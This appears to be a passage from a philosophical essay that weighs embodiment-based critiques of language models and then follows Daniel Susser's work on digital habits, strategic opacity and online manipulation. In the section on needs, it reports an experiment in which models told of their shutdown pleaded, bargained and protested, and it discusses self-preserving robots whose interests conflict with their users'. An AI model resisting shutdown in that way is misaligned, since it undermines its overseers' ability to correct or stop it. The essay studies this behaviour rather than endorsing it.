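### Would the missing thing make an observable difference?

Several writers do say this, and some of them also predict what machines won't be able to do. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) contrasts computers, which keep hardware and software as separate as possible, with organisms, which integrate the two and make their own parts. He lists seven marks of general intelligence and says algorithms are capable only of reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. In his view, they cannot use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguous or ill-defined situations, or create new ways of representing what they know.

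The claim about ill-defined situations can be tested, and the evidence so far is against it. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists often failed to capture whether a freelance project was finished, especially in design, where much of what clients want is hard to specify, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgment instead. A system that succeeds on 41% of the projects in such a collection is very probably handling some ill-defined work. Jaeger could answer that it only mimics the ability, since he allows that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. But if mimicry can be that good, his theory no longer predicts any observable failure.

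Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make more specific predictions in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that a language model relates words only to other words and so lacks the sense of time, mood and practical use that people get from living in a world. They expect models to scramble the order of events, break the mood of a scene and misuse objects. When they told GPT-4 that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, it placed the flashlight on the shelf. In another case, it had a man without an umbrella reach for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast.

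These errors would be good evidence if they were common, but Ackermann and Emanuilov give seven single examples from an old model and do not report how often such errors occur. They accept that newer models avoid some of them, but say that further training and added tools mask the underlying limit. That makes the theory hard to refute, because any correct answer can be put down to masking. Testing models without those additions, as they propose, would be fairer.

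Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, concedes much more. A language model's attention mechanism calculates how much each piece of a text bears on the others, and Shakeri accepts that the model can "zero in" on what is relevant without Dreyfus's regress of rules. But Shakeri says that the model lacks care, Heidegger's term for the way a person's own life matters to them, and that better algorithms cannot close this gap because it is not a gap in capability.

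Yet Shakeri also uses the lack of care to explain failures, such as a hospital program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients and cannot evaluate whether it should be cutting costs at all. One could test this by giving a language model the same task and checking whether its output includes an objection, but the result would not settle whether the model cares. Shakeri could attribute an objection to training that rewarded the model for sounding like a decent person. If there were no objection, a badly chosen goal would explain the failure just as well as a lack of care. The test would still give a hospital useful information about the model.

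Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that the difference lies in the speaker's situation. They see language as something people do together, at some risk to themselves, rather than as a stock of text that a model could capture. Their main example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation. A model can produce the same coded words, but it has no livelihood or community to lose if a platform removes the post. Anyone can observe this difference in what happens to the speaker afterward, but not in the post itself.

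Like Susser, Birhane and McGann think the simplest cases are bodily ones. They think the most basic kind of language is closer to an adult's exchanges with a baby than to grammatical sentences from a machine. They add that an Airbus teaches us nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. This is a good reason not to treat language models as theories of human speech. But an Airbus does fly, so the comparison is a poor reason to deny that the models have abilities of their own.

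Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the clearest criteria in *Transforming Agency*. They write that thinkers in Dreyfus's tradition had held that machines could not achieve open conversation or common sense, and that language models have upset this view. They still deny that the models are autonomous agents, for reasons one can check by examining how the systems are built and run. A language model does not produce itself, its own activity does not directly affect it, and it does not generate its own goals. It is also not the lasting source of its interactions, since it mostly runs only when someone writes to it.

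The last of these points has weakened. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as working for days on loosely defined problems and coordinating hundreds of other agents. People still choose the task, however. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence toward goals that depend on human design and use. The term describes current systems well, and Barandiaran and Almendros can accept it and keep their main point without predicting that the systems will fail at any particular task.

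### What models learn about the senses from text

If experience adds something that text leaves out, the difference should be easiest to find in words for things people see, smell and handle. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words, using the same instructions given to people in two earlier surveys. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or through actions with a particular body part.

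The researchers then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions. The six for the senses and bodily actions all came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. None came from Gemini, which had also learned from images, so learning from images does not by itself guarantee a human-like result.

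This supports the view that text carries less information about bodily experience than about other things. But the gap may be easier to close than an embodiment theorist would expect. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on people's ratings, then tested whether it grouped words by their sensory and bodily qualities as people do. Its score on English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved its grouping of English words by bodily action. Training in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the model had not gained a general understanding it could apply to any task.

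The model improved without eyes or hands, using only ratings from people who have them. This is a problem for Susser's claim that each intelligent system needs its own body, but not for the weaker claim that this knowledge must originally come from beings with bodies. The ratings are also a limited test, because someone can know that people catch a ball with their hands and still be unable to catch one. A test of action would be more relevant to Dreyfus's idea of know-how. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Simulated robots avoid many of the difficulties of real ones, but this is a large gain in a kind of skill that Dreyfus thought would depend on a body like ours.

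### Giving a network a need

A language model can easily write as if it had something to lose. Ackermann and Emanuilov told twelve models that they were about to be shut down, running each version of the message ten times per model, and scored the replies for pleading, bargaining and protest. Ten of the twelve used more of this language when an invented history of the model's reasoning came before the message, and most used less when they were first reminded that they had no self or goals. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were echoing what people write about survival. The experiment cannot prove that, but replies that change so readily with the wording are poor evidence of a real need.

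In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven tried to build a need into a neural network. The network learned to recognize handwritten digits, and the digits affected its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals the network was tested on recent images with both its current rate and the new one, and it switched to the new rate only if that improved accuracy.

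The researchers then made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 might suddenly count as a 9. When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. When labels were swapped after every hundred images or so, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept learning. The result held for both digits and pictures of clothing. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with one trained using Adam, a standard method that also adjusts how much a network's weights change at each step.

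The researchers credit the benefit to vulnerability, since the network depends on the things it classifies. Their published outline of the algorithm gives reason to doubt this. The learning rate changes according to the network's own label for a digit, whether or not that label is right, and only when the self-test favors the change. Misreading a digit therefore carries no direct penalty. The benefit may come simply from testing different learning rates and keeping the better one. The researchers did include a comparison network whose rate changed at random, but without any test. They could have checked this explanation by adding a network that tried random changes and used the same self-test.

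Even if vulnerability helped, the network would not have a body by Susser's definition. It would still exist at any learning rate, and its designers decided that accuracy was worth protecting. The experiment does show how someone might investigate his constitutive need, by building two systems that differ only in whether their mistakes threaten their own functioning and comparing how well they adapt. Later work on self-regulating networks includes *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites the experiment and extends self-regulation to several timescales.

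Man and colleagues also consider what might go wrong with robots designed to preserve themselves, a danger Susser does not discuss. They suggest giving such robots empathy, so that they can understand the interests of others as well as their own. A machine that depends on its intelligence to continue existing would have interests that could conflict with those of its users, and anyone who follows Susser's advice will have to deal with that conflict.

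## Skill, habit and hidden influence in Susser's later work

After the 2013 chapter, Susser turned from intelligent machines to the people who use technology. Magnuson (2015), in *Profile*, introduces him as a new philosophy professor at San José State University with an interest in public policy. He later moved to Penn State, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Daniel Susser* lists privacy, online influence and automated decision-making as his recent subjects. In this work he returns to the chapter's idea that people get through most of the day by practiced skill, without deliberating. He now asks what happens to that skill when people exercise it through computers and phones.

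### Habits and feedback

In *Transparent Media and the Development of Digital Habits* (2017), Susser begins with how people learn from the physical world. A driver who turns the wheel too far feels the car lurch and learns how much force to use. Someone who gets burned at a stove is less inclined to go so close again. With enough repetition, people can cook dinner while planning a lecture. They also repeat mistakes they would like to stop making, such as leaving the tap running while they brush their teeth.

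Susser thinks this learning is bodily. The feedback leaves people disposed to act a certain way next time, and they rarely recall what happened on earlier occasions and calculate the best option. Merleau-Ponty called this disposition "knowledge in the hands". He could find his way around his flat without picturing it, because his hands and legs were used to the distances. Susser says this kind of memory is not representational, which puts him closer to Dreyfus than to Bickhard on this point.

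People become skilled with tools in the same way, and the skill changes what they notice. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and forgets the hammer until the hammer stops working. Philosophers call this technological transparency, because the user sees through the tool to the task. Susser quotes Dreyfus's term for the user's state, "absorbed coping", which is very close to the skillful coping of the 2013 chapter. He also draws on Don Ihde, the founder of postphenomenology, a school that studies how technologies shape experience. Ihde distinguishes tools that people perceive through, such as glasses, from tools that they read, such as thermometers. A practiced user stops noticing either kind, but neither gives a neutral view of the world. A hearing aid, for example, amplifies voices and reduces the sound of the wind.

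Susser calls what happens inside a device when someone uses it the internal effects of an action. Using a hammer has few internal effects, so the user loses little by ignoring them. Each keystroke on a computer sets off a long series of events inside it, but the user sees only the resulting letter.

In his example, an office worker opens an email attachment that seems to come from a colleague, and it installs a keystroke logger, which records every key she presses and sends the record to its creator. She then logs in to her bank, and everything on the screen looks normal. Opening the attachment felt the same as opening a safe one, so nothing discourages her from opening the next one without checking it. If she discovers the theft months later, she may not connect it with the attachment. The same lack of feedback discourages good habits. Installing updates makes a computer more secure, but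 the user doesn't feel any safer and has little reason to do it again.

Users also miss many of the effects they have on other people. Someone who makes a hurtful joke in person can see the listener look away, but online they usually see only the words or pictures the other person chooses to send. Susser thinks this helps explain why civility is rarer online than it should be. That is plausible, but he does not measure the effect, and other differences, such as larger audiences, might explain as much.

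His contrast between the digital and physical worlds is also too sharp. Smoking feels pleasant for years before it causes disease, and asbestos dust gives a builder no warning. Feedback has to be prompt and clear enough to shape a habit, and for many physical harms, as for digital ones, it isn't.

### Strategic opacity

Susser's remedy is "strategic opacity", which means designing technology to interrupt its users at chosen moments so that they notice what they are doing. For example, one website where philosophers look for academic job news shows a message to people who refresh the page too often, suggesting that they block themselves from it for a while. Similarly, an email program could prompt the office worker to check the sender before she opened the attachment.

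Susser observes that people get used to such messages, and have clicked "I accept" so often that most no longer read the terms. He therefore draws on the legal scholar Ryan Calo's suggestion to replace some written notices with sounds, images or a display of the personal data a website has collected.

On Susser's account, however, users would presumably also stop noticing a familiar sound. The lurch of a car keeps its effect because the driver feels it only after steering badly. A warning about attachments would need to be nearly as selective, but an email program that could identify dangerous files that reliably could block them. Strategic opacity seems more useful where the right choice depends on what the user wants, as with the job seeker who keeps refreshing the page.

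### How other people can exploit a habit

The main worry in the 2017 chapter is that users do not notice what they are doing to their devices and to one another. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), which cites that chapter, Susser worries about what companies do to users who have stopped noticing the technology. He starts from choice architecture, the setting in which someone makes a decision. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had pointed out that a cafeteria can influence what people eat by putting some dishes at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each customer. Websites and apps can do this, using machine learning and the data they hold on each person.

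Susser's example of a company exploiting a habit is Uber, which raises fares when demand is high. Its app originally showed drivers a map with the busy areas in color and the exact size of the increase. Yellow meant that demand was rising, orange meant that higher fares might come soon, and red meant that they had arrived. In October 2015 Uber kept the colors but removed the figures. Susser argues that Uber got drivers used to the first map and then used the habits they had formed to steer them with the second. Drivers kept heading for the red areas without knowing how much more they would earn there, if anything.

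The drivers could see that the figures were gone, so the influence must have worked despite a visible change. Habit is a reasonable explanation, but Susser gives no data on how drivers responded. A researcher could compare drivers who had learned the old map with drivers who joined after the change. If both groups chased the red areas equally, the effect would come mainly from the colors rather than old habits.

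Susser again recommends strategic opacity but no longer thinks it is enough, because companies profit from influence that users do not notice. He also wants companies to disclose the purpose and methods of their systems and to have a strict duty of care that requires them to serve their users' interests.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The influence has to be intentional, and it usually exploits a weakness in how the person decides.

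They contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that they will earn more commission on summer evenings, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening to fire them, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. In each case the staff understand what she is doing and can explain afterward why they stayed, whereas people who have been manipulated do not fully understand why they acted as they did.

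Two further examples show that the definition depends on whether the person is aware of the influence, not on whether she chooses well. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but ought not to drink. She gives in, but she knew what they were doing, so they did not manipulate her. In the second, other friends, knowing she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say these friends did manipulate her, even though she agrees she made the better choice.

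Nobody can know everything that affects a decision, so the definition needs a limit. Susser and colleagues base it on the assumptions people can normally rely on. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials put it there to discourage smoking, so the influence is not hidden even if she doesn't know the psychology behind it. If the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would take up drinking, her guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

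Under this definition, only some of Uber's practices are manipulative. Susser and colleagues consider the colored maps manipulative because they mixed current demand with predictions, which misled drivers. They do not object on the same grounds to the app lining up the next ride before the current one ends, since drivers can see this happening. Messages urging drivers to reach an arbitrary earnings goal are not manipulative either, but they could become so if Uber secretly timed them to a driver's unpaid bills.

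Technological transparency matters less to these judgments than one might expect. Susser and colleagues argue that digital devices suit manipulators because users look through them, as they look through glasses. This habit makes people less likely to look for hidden influence, but a person absorbed in her phone can still recognize an advertisement. And a driver who studied the app closely would still not discover that the company knew when his rent was due, because the company keeps that secret.

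### Can manipulation leave a person autonomous?

In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation violates autonomy, a person's capacity to make decisions for reasons she accepts as her own. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock reply that manipulation need not violate autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock imagine an app called Breakthrough, whose maker wants people to live by their own values. It reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have influenced them, and prompts them to reconsider. It is guided partly by what its algorithm counts as good reasons. A user named Cordula drops several old friends, because those friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, so she appears autonomous. Yet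 the app seems to have too much power over her, and they conclude that it manipulates her.

The definition in *Online Manipulation* suggests an answer. If Cordula understands how the app influences her, it does not manipulate her, however powerful it is. If the algorithm steers her in ways she could not easily discover, it manipulates her, but then she does not fully understand why she dropped her friends, and it is no longer obvious that she is autonomous. This answer works only if manipulation has to be hidden, which Klenk and Hancock question in a footnote.

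Their more general argument is harder to answer. Suppose Cordula endorses eating healthily. We can ask what led her to endorse it, then what led her to accept those reasons, and so on without end. Someone could have manipulated her at any point. If autonomy required every earlier influence to be free of manipulation, hardly anyone would be autonomous. Klenk and Hancock conclude that any reasonable account must accept that some manipulated people are autonomous.

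Susser and colleagues set a lower standard. They accept that people act from habit and emotion, and they do not require anyone to examine every choice, only that a person could identify and endorse her reasons if she did reflect.

This modest standard fits poorly with their own martini example. The woman who declined to drink could truthfully say that alcohol is fattening and that she had good reason to avoid it, leaving out only her friends' plan to show her the articles. If a rough account of her reasons is enough, her choice looks autonomous even though her friends manipulated her.

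Susser and colleagues would do better to say that manipulation always damages autonomy to some extent but does not always destroy it. They come close to this when they suggest that manipulation may be a matter of degree, and they allow that it can be justified, for instance to save a life. Klenk and Hancock's argument does not refute this weaker claim, but it leaves open how much damage a particular practice causes. Klenk and Hancock call for research into the experiences that make people feel their autonomy is compromised. Such research could identify pressure that people notice, but it would easily miss influence that its targets do not know about, which is the kind that worries Susser most.

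The concept of manipulation remains unsettled. In *Ethics Of Generative AI And Manipulation* (2025), Klenk still sees a need for an appropriate account of it, now to help people develop generative AI responsibly.

### What carries over from the 2013 chapter

Susser keeps his account of skill in his later work. In 2013 and again in 2017, he relies on Dreyfus, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to argue that people usually act well without first representing the situation and reasoning about it. Bickhard, thermodynamics and the question of what would make a machine intelligent do not appear in the 2017 chapter or the three articles of 2019, where AI is mainly a tool for influencing people or making decisions about them.

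The nearest parallel to Bickhard is a passage Susser quotes from the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey compares habits to breathing and digestion, because all of them require an organism and its environment to work together. Susser does not connect habits with recursive self-maintenance, though Bickhard might.

Susser does not cite the 2013 chapter in these texts or connect it to his later work, though a reader can see it as foreshadowing that work. The resemblance could come simply from his continued use of the same philosophers, whom other writers on technology also use. The word "autonomous" is not evidence of a link, because Bickhard applies it even to bacteria, while Susser's later work is about people who can reflect on their reasons.

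The emphasis also changes. In 2013, Susser treats skill that needs no reflection as the basis of intelligence, while his 2019 work stresses that the same skill can leave people open to influences they would want to know about. The two views are compatible because, for autonomy, Susser and colleagues require only that people be *able* to reflect on their reasons. An expert driver can brake without thinking and still act autonomously, so long as nobody has secretly interfered with what she is responding to.

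In Dreyfus's work, a body's vulnerability helps explain why anything matters to a person. In his later work, Susser and his colleagues mention the vulnerabilities all people share because they have bodies, but concentrate on those that differ between people, such as poverty or a particular fear, which a manipulator can find and exploit.

Susser is now an associate professor of information science at Cornell, according to CNY Corridor's *Daniel Susser*. The citation database Rankless, in *Daniel Susser*, lists three recurring topics in his papers as of 2026: the ethics and social effects of AI, privacy and security, and social media and politics. Embodiment is not among them, but the categories are broad, so he could still have written a paper on it.
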